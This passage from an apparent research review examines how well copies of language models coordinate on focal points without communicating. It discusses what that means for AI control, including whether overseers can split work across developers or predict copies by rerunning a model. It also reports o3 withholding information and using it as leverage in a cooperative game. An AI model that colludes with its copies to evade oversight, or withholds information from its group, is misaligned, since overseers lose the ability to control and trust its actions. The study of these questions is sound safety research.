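The answers to the questions also count against part of Bacharach's original theory, which assumes that a feature's availability is constant and that players who notice the feature estimate its availability correctly. In this experiment people disagreed about what others would notice, and their estimates changed from game to game. On average they put the chance that others had noticed the colours at 87%, the shapes at 83% and the order at 71%. They still acted on these estimates, choosing the object with the odd colour more often when they were more confident that others had noticed the colours. So the v in the thresholds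 is best read as a player's own estimate, which may be wrong.

### Why copies have less to doubt

Copies of one language model share their training, so a copy that has noticed the prime has evidence about its partner that a stranger would not have.

If the model has no randomness and both copies receive exactly the same input, they will notice the same things, and v is 1. In practice a model's output usually varies from run to run. Suppose it notices the prime on some fraction a of its runs, and has no idea what that fraction is, so that every value from 0 to 1 seems equally likely. Before seeing the list, a copy should give its partner a 1/2 chance of noticing. Once the copy has noticed the prime itself, high values of a become more probable, and the chance for its partner rises to

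(average of a²) / (average of a) = (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3

This is above both thresholds for the list. If the partner were an unrelated model whose habits were equally unknown, the copy could infer nothing about the partner from its own success, and its estimate would stay at 1/2. With that estimate, choosing 2027 is the better reply if other noticers choose it, but it does no better than the convention of using the first or last number.

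A copy can only reason this way if it knows or suspects that its partner is a copy. Otherwise it has the same doubts as the noticers who chose black when paired with a stranger. It also has to consider whether its partner received the same instructions, because a copy that has just spent an hour on number theory may look for primes when another copy does not. People who play against themselves have an advantage because they can remember what they chose the first time and why.

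Being alike helps copies less when several options stand out. They should rank unusual features in much the same way, but if the ranking is close, small random differences could change which one comes first. If each copy independently settles on 2027 in 60% of runs and on 2047 in the other 40%, the two match 52% of the time, barely better than with the first and last numbers. Similarity is not always an advantage in games without focal points either. *Coordination and Sophistication* (Alaoui, Janezic and Penta, 2022) predicts that in some of these games, players are more likely to coordinate if they believe that their abilities differ.

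A player who knows that its partner is a copy may still fail to find the focal point. Many of Blume and Gneezy's participants could not find the distinct sector even when they were their own partners. Two copies of a model that never thinks of primes would have the same problem with the list. They could be certain that their abilities were identical and still match only half the time when choosing between the first and last numbers.

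## How well do copies of one language model coordinate, and is it reasoning or habit?

Two copies of a model that always answers "blue" when asked for a colour will match every time, even if neither considers the other. The 72% match rate among copies of one model, compared with 31% among people, could therefore come from habit rather than skill at coordinating. To find out, researchers need to know how often copies match when nobody asks them to.

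Ballestero and colleagues put their twelve open questions to players under three different instructions. The first asked only for a valid answer. The second promised a reward for giving the same answer as another player, and the third promised one for giving a different answer. The players were 301 people in the United States, who each worked under one of the instructions and could earn a $1 bonus, and 16 language models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. Each model answered every question 50 times under each instruction, always in a new conversation with no memory of the others. These were the average match rates:

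| | Free to pick | Trying to match | Trying to differ |
|--|--|--|--|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

The first column measures habit, or primary salience. The questions are the same in all three columns, so the other two show how far players adjust when they have a reason to match or differ. Both people and models adjusted in the right direction.

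Copies led people by 44 points when both were picking freely and by 41 points when both were trying to match. Trying to match added 14 points for copies and 17 for people, so on these figures habit accounts for the whole lead.

That comparison is slightly unfair to the models, because the instructions to match or differ also told them to think thoroughly, and the instruction to pick did not. Ballestero and colleagues repeated the free picking with that sentence added, using the 14 models that were still available, and the match rate fell from 57% to 45%. The same models averaged about 73% when trying to match, so trying to match raised the rate by about 28 percentage points. By this measure, habit accounts for about three quarters of the models' lead over people.

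### The shared-bias objection

*Can LLMs Coordinate?*, an informal experiment on the discussion forum LessWrong, gave 75 short prompts to five reasoning models from different companies. Each model was told that it would score a point for every other model that gave exactly the same answer. On average, two models agreed about 43% of the time. All five chose 7 as "a number between 1 and 10" and answered "a minor lake" with "pond". The experiment drew the objection that this kind of matching is not coordination.

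One commenter thought this looked like "shared bias, not mutual reasoning". On this view, the models were repeating patterns from similar training data, and the experiment couldn't show otherwise. The author replied by quoting Claude's reasoning about the prompt "an island", where Claude looked for an answer that other models would converge on. But the author agreed it would be interesting to see how the models answered when they didn't know about matching.

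The commenter is probably right about the number 7. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that a model asked for a random whole number from 1 to 10 gave 7 in 97% of 200 attempts. Models that share a habit this strong can pick the same number without reasoning about each other's choices.

Ballestero and colleagues have the baseline that the LessWrong experiment lacked, and it rules out the simplest form of the objection. If copies only repeated their favourite answers, asking them to match would change nothing. In fact it raised the match rate for 12 of the 16 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 61% to 85%, and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model went from 37% to 74%. The answers changed too. These were the most common ones, with the 16 models pooled together:

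| | People, free to pick | People, trying to match | Models, free to pick | Models, trying to match |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Positive number | 2 (20%) | 2 (33%) | 7 (37%) | 1 (79%) |
| Letter | A (42%) | A (73%) | A (27%) | E (50%) |
| Shape | Triangle (33%) | Square (49%) | Triangle (38%) | Circle (63%) |
| Month | April (12%) | November (36%) | January (23%) | January (51%) |

When trying to match a partner, the models chose 1, as many of Schelling's respondents had, although 1 made up only 6% of their free picks. A model that knew this and expected its partner to answer out of habit would have chosen 7 or 42, which together made up 70% of the free picks.

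The answers for the month show how the focal point depends on the information players have. The human participants answered on 24 November, and many of those trying to match seem to have chosen November because it was the current month. The models' prompts contained no date, and about half of their answers were January.

The objection fits a few models better. Copies of Gemma 3 27B matched 92% of the time when picking freely, 92% when trying to match and 93% when trying to differ, so the instructions made almost no difference. Copies of Claude 4 Sonnet matched 89% of the time when picking freely but only 79% when trying to match. The model wrote no reasoning when picking freely and a fair amount when trying to match, so deliberation may have disrupted a habit that would have worked better.

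### What the models wrote before answering

Ballestero and colleagues also studied the reasoning that models wrote before they answered. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash sort each text by its main strategy, without telling it which instruction the model had received. Models picking freely mostly gave no strategy or settled for whatever came to mind first. Models trying to match mostly relied on secondary salience (guessing at the partner's habits) or Schelling salience. Models trying to differ mostly looked for something obscure.

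Models trying to match used strategic reasoning suited to that goal 68 percentage points more often than models picking freely, but their match rate was only 14 points higher. Models trying to differ also used suitable reasoning 68 points more often, and their match rate was 31 points lower. So models often described a sensible strategy and then gave the answer they would have given anyway, or one that did no better.

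The written reasoning is weaker evidence than the choices. A text about how to match a partner reveals which instruction the model received, so the sorting was not really blind. A written strategy also may not be what produced the answer. GPT-4o wrote no reasoning in its 600 attempts to match, yet its match rate was 74%, compared with 54% when it picked freely.

GPT-4o's result is also consistent with a subtler version of the shared-bias objection. Models were trained on text about coordination puzzles, and may have learned to answer them with "1" or "Paris", much as they have learned to say "7" when asked for a random number. The instruction to match would then trigger a second habit. Copies that relied on learned answers could fail at a problem unlike any in their training data, where copies that reasoned about each other might succeed. On familiar problems, an outsider might not care about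 the difference, since the copies would still converge when they had a reason to.

### Telling a model who its partner is

If copies reason about each other, knowing that the partner is a copy should help them. In the main experiment, the prompt mentioned only "another LLM". When Ballestero and colleagues told the models that the partner was using an identical copy, the match rate rose by 1.7 points among those trying to match and fell by 2.0 points among those trying to differ. Both effects were statistically significant but tiny. Telling the models that the partner was a person changed the rates by about one point.

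The models' reasoning reflected the information about their partner. It mentioned the right kind of partner, and when that partner was a copy, it relied more on Schelling salience and less on guesses about the partner's habits. Their match rate hardly changed, as the learned-answer explanation predicts. This isn't conclusive, because copies that all switched to the same new answer would match as often as before.

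The same information did harm in a game where the players need a code. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which Alice sees either a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess adds 10 to the pair's score and a wrong one subtracts 10. Alice can switch on a light, which doesn't affect the score, or remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, which subtracts 5. The light could stand for either animal, and both codes would work perfectly if the players shared one, but they have no chance to agree. The safe plan is to remove the wall and finish with 5.

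As Alice, GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time. When Hayler and colleagues told it that Bob was an identical instance of itself, it did so only about 5% of the time. Otherwise it turned on the light whichever animal it saw, so Bob could not infer the animal from the light. It behaved as if copies were certain to share a natural code, but it had no consistent code. Newer models may avoid this mistake. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, found that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 coordinated well across independent runs of other games when they could write their strategies as code and test them.

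Telling a model that it is playing against itself can also change how willing it is to cooperate when interests conflict. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) tested this with a game in which players decide how much to contribute to a shared pot. Models that were told this changed their contributions in more than half of the prompt combinations. Most contributed less when prompted to serve the group, and more when prompted to be selfish. These shifts were small, and they concern willingness to cooperate more than the ability to find a focal point.

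### Making copies less alike

A language model produces text one piece at a time, drawing each piece from a list of candidates with different probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most likely candidate, so two copies with the same input should give the same answer. They should therefore always succeed in a game that rewards matching answers and always fail in one that rewards different answers.

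Ballestero and colleagues reran the experiment with ten of the models at the lowest and highest temperatures each allowed. Under all three instructions, the match rate rose at the lowest temperature and fell at the highest. Raising the temperature therefore makes copies better at differing but worse at matching. Even at the extremes, copies remained better than people at matching and worse at differing.

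Pairing different models also lowers the match rate under all three instructions. Two different models still match much more often than two people do, so models from different developers must share some of what copies have in common. Pairs that agreed more when picking freely also tended to agree more under the other two instructions, which is further evidence that habit matters even when models have a reason to depart from it.

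Ballestero and colleagues also gave each copy a persona based on the people in the experiment, such as a 31-year-old male teacher. This brought the copies' match rates closer to those of people, but the copies were still worse than people at differing. For pairs drawn from all the models, personas reduced success at matching and did not improve differing.

### Why copies find it hard to differ

Differing should be easier than matching. There are thousands of cities, so two players who each named one at random would almost never name the same one. In general, a player who chooses uniformly among n options differs from a partner with probability (n − 1)/n and matches with probability 1/n, however the partner chooses.

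When asked to list 100 cities or 100 flowers, most of the models listed nearly 100, so they had enough answers to choose from. When Ballestero and colleagues had 14 of the models write such a list and then choose from it at random, copies matched 12% of the time, compared with 26% when the same models were simply trying to differ. The models could therefore have differed more often than they did, though truly random choices from these lists would have matched only about 2% of the time.

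Newer models still randomise poorly. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) asked six models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, to choose between two letters with stated probabilities, such as 1/3 and 2/3. When they reasoned before answering, Haiku and Gemini chose the more likely letter every time, and Luna did so in all but 6 of 960 attempts. Each treated the instruction to randomise as a question with a best answer. When the models could request random numbers from a tool, all six came close to the stated probabilities.

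Reasoning about the partner does not solve the problem either, if the partner reasons in the same way. If each copy expects the other to take the red ball, both take the blue one and collide. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) call this the symmetry trap in *Theory of Scene*. In one of their tests, two copies had to collect eight balls in ten steps without communicating, and a ball counted only if exactly one of them reached for it. At temperature zero, the copies never finished, even when one was labelled "Leader" and the other "Follower". Copies that tried to predict each other were right more than 90% of the time when they needed to choose the same ball, but only about 30% of the time when they needed different ones.

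A rule for using the labels helped the copies coordinate. Yuan and colleagues instructed each copy to work out how the team should divide the task and then take the part that belonged to its own role. Across their tests with balls and similar targets, teams succeeded 99.6% of the time with this method, compared with 71.1% when the copies predicted each other.

*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found the same contrast among 13 models that were told their partner was the same model. Scores in each game ranged from −1 for the worst joint outcome to 1 for the best, with 0 for an equilibrium in which the players act independently. Several small open-weight models scored above 0 in games that rewarded matching but below −0.5 in games that rewarded differing. Two newer models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did well in both.

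To choose differently much more than half the time, the copies of those two models must have had something to distinguish them. Without it, both copies choose option A with the same probability p and option B otherwise, so they differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than one half. In these games one copy was Player 1 and the other Player 2, and the stronger models may have used that.

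### Copies that match are easy to predict

AI agents that fail to choose differently can get worse results in ordinary uses. Ballestero and colleagues give the example of two employers whose AI agents screen the same applicants by reading either their CVs or their letters. When the agents read different kinds of document, 73% of the people each employer hires are highly productive, compared with 69% when both read the same kind and make the same mistakes.

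The failure has an advantage for oversight, because an observer who can run the same model can predict a copy's answer at least as often as two copies match. If the model gives answer j with probability p_j, two copies match with probability Σp_j². An observer who runs the model once on the same prompt and guesses that the next copy will give the same answer is right equally often, because the observer's run is just another copy. Running the model many times and guessing its most common answer works at least as well, since the largest p_j is never smaller than Σp_j².

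So the match rate is also a minimum for how well such an observer can predict the model. For the 16 models, it averages 72% when they are trying to match. Even when they are trying to differ, the observer would guess right at least 27% of the time. Ruling out a favourite answer may only replace it with another predictable one. When asked for a random number from 1 to 100, the model that favoured 7 gave 42 in 78% of attempts, and when the prompt forbade 42, it gave 37 in 52% of them.

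Foster tested what an opponent could gain from this in a game where one player wins if their choices match and the other wins if they differ. The opponent learned from half of a model's replies and then played against the other half. Although the models had access to random numbers, the opponent earned between 4% and 14% more than the equilibrium payoff against four of the six models. It made no significant gain against Haiku and Luna, which used the random numbers in most of their decisions.

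Random numbers would not help copies that wanted to meet at a focal point. If each copy drew its own numbers, both its partner and an observer would find its choice hard to predict. An observer who can run the same model therefore has a good chance of finding the copies' focal point, however obscure it is. The observer must know what the copies have seen and recognise which of their many choices they are trying to match.

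## Does the ability to coordinate rise with capability?

Copies of one model give matching answers more often than people do, mostly because they share the same defaults. This doesn't show whether stronger models coordinate better than weaker ones. Studies of this question use "capability" to mean at least three things: model size, reasoning effort and benchmark score.

Model size is the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training, and is usually given in billions (B). Reasoning effort is how much reasoning text a model generates before it answers. Users of many recent models can set it to low, medium or high. A benchmark score is a model's result on general tests of knowledge and problem-solving.

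A model's size, training and reasoning effort don't always rise together. A new small model can outscore an old large one, and raising a model's reasoning effort adds nothing to what it learned in training. The three could also affect coordination in different ways. A larger model usually knows more, which may help it find a focal point or may give it more competing options. More reasoning effort gives a model more time to think about its partner. A benchmark score reflects all three together, so a link between scores and coordination would not show which of them mattered.

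### A pool of models against people in Nottingham

Aharon and colleagues gave more than 20 models the 28 questions that Bardsley and colleagues had put to people, 14 in Amsterdam and 14 in Nottingham. The models had the same three tasks as the people (picking, guessing and coordinating) and answered each question 90 times, 30 with each of three random orderings of the options.

The main comparison pools seven models: three 70B-parameter versions of Meta's Llama, two 72B versions of Alibaba's Qwen, and the 20B and 120B versions of OpenAI's GPT-oss. The models did better than people on both sets of questions when everyone was free to pick. When coordinating, they did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones.

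The appendix also gives results for Llama and Qwen separately. These are the normalised match rates, averaged over the questions, where random choice scores about 1:

| | People | Llama | Qwen |
|--|--|--|--|
| Amsterdam, free to pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, guessing | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam, coordinating | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, free to pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
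| Nottingham, guessing | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham, coordinating | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

So the Llama models beat people in Nottingham, by 2.50 to 2.18, although the pool that contains them lost. (Aharon and colleagues also write that people still outperform single families on the Nottingham questions, which fits Qwen's score but not Llama's.)

Pooling lowers the score because a pool contains pairs from different families. Suppose that, on a question with five options, the three Llama models always choose Florida, the two Qwen models Colorado and the two GPT-oss models Nevada. Each family alone would score 5, the maximum. Two answers drawn from the whole pool would come from the same family with probability (3² + 2² + 2²)/7² ≈ 0.35, so the pool would score only about 1.7, even though each model is perfectly consistent.

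Combining people with models has a similar effect. When Aharon and colleagues drew answers from a mixture of people and GPT-oss-120B, the coordination score in Nottingham was 0.87 lower than for people alone.

The table also fits the earlier finding about habit. In Nottingham, people's score rose by 0.98 between picking and coordinating, while Llama's rose by 0.29 and Qwen's by 0.15. Llama still scored higher than people at coordinating because its picking score was so much higher than theirs.

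The pool did worst relative to people on three of the Nottingham questions. One offered Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. People trying to match overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, but the models were split between two answers. Another offered five prizes, including money, chocolate and nothing. People chose money and scored 4.33, while the models most often chose chocolate and scored 2.71. On the third, the question about Florida and Ontario, the models tended to choose whichever option came first.

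The models already contained the information they needed to do better. When a prompt told them that they and their partner were from Nottingham, they chose Saturday night almost every time and scored 4.74 on that question. With this prompt, the pool matched or beat people on both sets of questions. In the terms of variable frame theory, the fact that Saturday night was special was not part of the models' frame until the prompt put it there. A low score on such a question is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot find the focal point.

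### Model size

Aharon and colleagues also ran seven Llama models, from 1B to 70B parameters, and about a dozen Qwen models, from 0.5B to 72B. They charted the scores for both sets of questions but described no trend with size. They conclude that scale helps, but the gains they list come from a different game.

In that game, the Bargaining Table, two players occupy different squares of a nine-by-nine board that also holds several discs, each with a value. Without communicating, each player assigns every disc to one of the two players. If they assign a disc to the same player, that player gets its value. If they disagree, both lose 20% of its value.

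For example, one game has discs worth 3, 3, 3, 1 and 2. A natural focal point is to give each disc to the nearer player. The first player then gets the first two discs and the second player gets the other three, so each gets 6. If the first player claims everything while the second follows the rule, the first gets 6 − 1.2 = 4.8 and the second gets −1.2. If both claim everything, each loses 2.4.

Aharon and colleagues compared the models' assignments with those university students made in an earlier experiment. With the plain prompt, moving from GPT-oss-20B to GPT-oss-120B raised the human side's mean payoff from 18.81 to 32.03, while the model's payoff hardly changed (28.47 to 28.53). Their combined payoff was about 47 with the smaller model and 61 with the larger one, compared with about 51 for two humans.

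The rules partly explain why the human side gained so much more. Suppose a model and the human both claim a disc of value v. If the model drops its claim, it saves 0.2v and the human gains 1.2v, six times as much. But if this were the whole explanation, the model's payoff should have risen by about 2.2. The model probably also gave up some discs that the human would have let it keep.

The human side did better with the larger model under all five prompts that Aharon and colleagues tried, including one that told the model to maximise its own payoff. But the smaller model's deficit was partly due to prompting. When the prompt told the smaller model to anticipate the other player's moves, the human side's payoff rose from 18.81 to 26.44, more than halfway to the larger model's result.

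This is the clearest evidence that size helps, but it comes from two models in one family. The game also rewards willingness to share, so a higher payoff may reflect that willingness as well as skill at finding the focal point.

Hayler and colleagues found a case where a larger model did worse than a smaller one. In their game with the cat, the dog and the light, Qwen3-14B made the safe choice of removing the wall more than 95% of the time. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which has about a trillion parameters and is far better at mathematics and coding, turned on the light whichever animal it saw. Ministral-14B made the same mistake, so small models did not always succeed either.

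Coordinating well includes recognising when there is no focal point to rely on, and the larger Qwen model failed to do this. A model that knows more may also more easily invent a reason why one code is the natural choice. Gemini 3 Pro, for instance, acknowledged in its reasoning that neither code was inherently preferable, then chose one anyway.

*The Influence of Scaffolds on Coordination Scaling Laws in LLM Agents*, a 2025 workshop paper by Meireles, Bhati and colleagues, reports that larger models collaborated better in a two-player cooking game if their scaffold told them clearly how to collaborate. A scaffold is the set of prompts and software through which a model acts as an agent. The result held whether a model worked with itself or with another model. Without such instructions, the models struggled to develop a method of their own, and size no longer predicted how well they collaborated.

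In the cooking game, larger models were better at following the shared rule they received, but players looking for a focal point have to find the rule themselves. The game also takes planning and communication, so it is not a test of focal points.

### Reasoning effort

Aharon and colleagues ran both sizes of GPT-oss at low, medium and high reasoning effort. They found no clear evidence that more effort improved coordination on the Amsterdam and Nottingham questions, and in some cases it lowered the score. More effort made no consistent difference in the Bargaining Table either. With the plain prompt, the human side's mean payoff was 24.88 at low effort, 26.75 at medium and 24.61 at high, and the model's own payoff stayed between 28 and 29.

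One explanation comes from the models' written reasoning. At higher effort, GPT-oss-120B often wrote increasingly elaborate arguments and then chose the first option. Aharon and colleagues call this rule arbitrary because they had shuffled the options.

But the prompt didn't mention that the partner might see a different order, and the rule always works for two players who see the same list. In this experiment, a model that followed the rule would match itself only when both answers came from the same ordering. If each of the three orderings began with a different option, that would happen about a third of the time, for a score of about 1.6 on a question with five options. So the results understate how well the rule would work for copies that receive identical prompts, as copies in a real deployment often might.

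Hayler and colleagues found that the effect of effort depended on the model. With more effort, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 mini did worse at the game with the light because they more often imagined a shared convention that did not exist. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 made the safe choice more often with more effort. Perhaps a stronger model is more likely to use the extra effort to notice that its preferred code is arbitrary, but two models are not enough to establish that.

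Reasoning also had mixed effects in a game where groups had up to 15 rounds to make their numbers add up to a hidden target. In this game, from *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026), each player submitted a number every round. The players then learned whether the total was too high or too low, and in some games by how much.

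In groups of two or three that learned the size of the error, people needed 4.3 rounds on average. Asking DeepSeek-V3 to reason step by step reduced its average from 8.5 rounds to 5.4, but the same request increased Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 7.2 to 9.0. In general, the models changed their numbers too often and by too much. For example, if three players learn that their total is 30 too low and each adds 30, the total becomes 60 too high. In large groups, about a fifth of the people made the total easier to control by keeping the same number for a whole game, but no model did this.

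These older models were adjusting to feedback, not looking for a focal point, so the experiment has only limited bearing on the question. It does illustrate why reasoning harder may not help. Each player can work out the right correction for the group, but if they all make it, the group still fails.

These studies give little reason to expect that more effort will reliably improve coordination. Cognitive hierarchy theory predicts roughly this for games with a clear favourite, where a player who thinks one step ahead already has the right answer. It is less clear what to expect in games where players have to work to find the focal point.

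### Benchmark scores and the newest models

The strongest evidence that coordination improves with general capability comes from Chirra and colleagues, who tested models from late 2026. One of their games was Overcooked V2, in which two players work in the same kitchen. Each model had two hours to write a program that could play both roles, and could test the program only by pairing it with itself. The researchers then paired programs from separate runs that used differently worded prompts and shared no memory.

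They used six kitchen layouts and ran each model six times on each. These are the average scores over the six layouts:

| Model | Program paired with itself | Programs from separate runs | Share of score kept |
|--|--|--|--|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89 | 66 | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 109 | 92 | 85% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 139 | 118 | 85% |
| GPT-5.5 | 147 | 118 | 80% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 161 | 132 | 82% |
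| Claude Opus 5 | 178 | 156 | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 181 | 159 | 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 179 | 170 | 95% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 185 | 176 | 95% |

Much of the rise in the middle column comes from stronger models writing programs that play the game better, as the first column of scores shows. The last column is a better measure of coordination because it gives a program's score with an unfamiliar partner as a percentage of its score with itself. That percentage also rises, from 74% for the weakest model to 95% for the two strongest. For comparison, an older method that learns only by playing with itself averaged 171 when paired with itself and −17 when paired across separate runs.

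The strongest models probably did not just recall good solutions. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six layouts when asked, and the models also did well on two layouts that Chirra and colleagues had designed themselves. In the card game Hanabi, however, the four strongest models scored between 18.7 and 19.5 across separate runs, so among them scores showed little sign of rising with capability.

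The models' instructions made a large difference. The models in the results above were told to prepare for an independently written partner. When Chirra and colleagues told models only to score as highly as possible with themselves, the more capable models did better at that but lost more when paired with a program from another run. So more capable models are better both at making themselves compatible with unfamiliar partners and at developing private conventions that those partners can't follow.

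The models were instructed not to rely on private conventions, and their programs could adapt to their partners during the game. A program that adapts well has less need of a focal point. High scores in Overcooked are therefore good evidence that stronger models work better with unfamiliar partners, but only indirect evidence that they would choose the same option when each has one chance and no feedback.

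In the simpler game with the light, Hayler and colleagues found that the newer GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than GPT-5.2, removing the wall far less often. The contrast with Overcooked may be partly due to the chance to test and revise a program, which Chirra and colleagues found was essential for consistently high scores across runs.

Other comparisons found no relationship between coordination and benchmark scores. For example, Tan and colleagues compared 14 models in a game where copies could exchange answers only by choosing the same page title. The exchange of answers did not increase with the models' accuracy on a broad knowledge test.

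Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tested eight models in a game where models lost nothing by helping each other. Ten copies of a model each held different pieces of information and needed pieces from the others to complete their tasks. They could see who held each piece and ask for it, and were told to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 completed only 17% as many tasks as a group that played perfectly, while the weaker o3-mini completed 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 79%.

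Yadav and colleagues found almost no correlation (r = 0.16) between the groups' performance and the models' scores on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' preferences. With only eight models, however, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the true correlation could be strong in either direction.

o3 seems to have done badly because it withheld information. When the software automatically answered every request for information, groups of o3 agents reached 95% of the maximum, so they could ask for what they needed and complete their tasks. When the software made the requests and the agents had to answer them, the groups reached only 15%. In about 39% of its private notes, o3 wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage. A small payment for sharing nearly tripled its performance.

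This way of separating willingness from skill isn't perfect. Automatic requests should only have made the task easier, but they reduced o3-mini's performance from 50% to 17%, so they must have changed how the agents behaved. Still, a capable model may perform badly because it doesn't try to help.

The game does not test focal points, because the agents could send messages and each had an obviously best action. It is better evidence of whether models would use an ability to coordinate than of whether they have one. It is also a reason to be cautious about other results, since a low score in any game with mixed motives could reflect unwillingness to coordinate rather than inability.

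### Few test items need insight

Schelling's mathematicians had an advantage because finding a centre of gravity takes skill. Most questions in these experiments have focal points that take no skill to find, such as the number 1, the colour red or Saturday night. If weak models can already find the focal point, stronger ones have little room to improve. A flat relationship between capability and match rate on such questions is therefore not evidence against Schelling's idea.

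Games with competing focal points often have the same limitation. Hayler and colleagues designed one in which players choose among levers. One lever pays 1.01, more than any other, and another is marked with a big red arrow. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the lever that paid the most, and Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one with the arrow in all six of its runs. Both focal points are easy to see, so the hard part is choosing between them.

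One of the Nottingham questions has a focal point that takes some knowledge to find. It offers the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000. People guessing what others would pick mostly chose 2000, which stands out as a round number and the only year not next to another on the list. Aharon and colleagues report that many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime.

Finding the prime did not help a model match people's choices, because few people would have noticed it. Extra knowledge also added another competing option. When prompted to think like someone from Nottingham and to use high reasoning effort, GPT-oss-120B often chose 1978, the year the football club Nottingham Forest won the league. Greater capability may therefore change which option a model chooses without raising its match rate.

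A better test of Schelling's idea would use questions like Blume and Gneezy's disk, on which many people missed the distinct sector. The experimenter would shuffle the options so that models could not coordinate by choosing the first, and would avoid options that models already favour. The experimenter would also ask each model directly to identify the distinctive option. If strong models could identify it and weak ones could not, but both groups matched each other's choices equally often, the strong models would have the skill without using it to coordinate. If only the strong models converged on the distinctive option, their advantage would come from an insight that the weak ones lacked.

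## Do strong models share focal points with one another?

If a focal point takes insight to find, strong models can meet there only if they all have the same insight. How likely that is depends on how closely the models are related. Copies of one model share all their training. Models in one family, such as the different sizes of Llama, come from the same developer and usually share much of their data and methods. Models from different developers share only what those developers happened to do the same way, such as training on the same public text.

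The worry for AI control is greatest if strong models from different developers share focal points. An overseer who fears that copies of one model will coordinate can divide the work among models from several companies, but this helps little if all strong models find the same options obvious.

Relatedness does help models match. In the experiment by Ballestero and colleagues, copies of the same model succeeded 72% of the time when trying to match, and different models 52%. Copies may also share more than is visible in their answers. In subliminal learning, a "teacher" model with a prompt that makes it obsessed with cats writes unrelated text, such as sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers sometimes becomes fond of cats too. Cloud and colleagues, who described the effect in 2025, found it mainly when teacher and student had the same base model.

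*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes subliminal learning to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added parameters, so the effect may depend on how the student is trained. Subliminal learning is also only indirect evidence about focal points, because the student acquires the trait through extra training, which players in a coordination game don't get.

### Do strong models make the same mistakes?

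Models from different developers often give the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, took multiple-choice questions that two models had both got wrong and counted how often the two had chosen the same option. Their data came from two public leaderboards. The one run by the company Hugging Face covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford University's HELM covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. They then used a regression to estimate how much a shared company, a shared architecture and high accuracy each added to the rate of agreement:

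| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|--|--|--|
| Agreement if wrong answers were random | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| Average agreement between two models | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Added if both come from one company | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Added if both have the same base architecture | 0.08 | no data |
| Added if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 0.05 | 0.14 |

Accurate models tend to make the same mistakes even when different companies built them. On HELM, high accuracy increased the overlap in two models' mistakes far more than a shared company did. On Hugging Face, high accuracy increased it less than a shared company and architecture did together.

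However, models from different companies may still be closely related. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two models. Some of the convergence between companies' models may therefore come from undisclosed relationships between them.

Simply counting how often two models agree would be misleading, because two accurate models agree whenever both are right. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by looking only at errors. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, keep all the answers and correct for accuracy with a measure called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement):

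CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the match rate between the two models, if each draws its answer using the probabilities it assigns to the options. Expected agreement is the match rate of two unrelated models that are equally accurate and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. If the models' accuracies are a₁ and a₂ and every question has k options, expected agreement is

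a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(k − 1)

Suppose two models agree on 80% of a set of four-option questions. If each model is right half the time, expected agreement is 0.25 + 0.25/3 ≈ 0.33, and CAPA is (0.80 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.70. If each is right 80% of the time, expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3 ≈ 0.65, and CAPA is only about 0.42. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than unrelated models would.

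Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy, then compared each model with others in its group from different developers. CAPA rose with accuracy on both benchmarks and within individual question categories. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Question difficulty explained little of the trend.

Both studies used the Hugging Face leaderboard, so they support each other less than they seem to. The models they tested also date from mid-2025 or earlier. Some shared errors may come from the questions, because when an answer key is wrong, models that agree on the true answer appear to share a mistake. Questions with wrong keys account for a growing share of the apparent errors as models improve.

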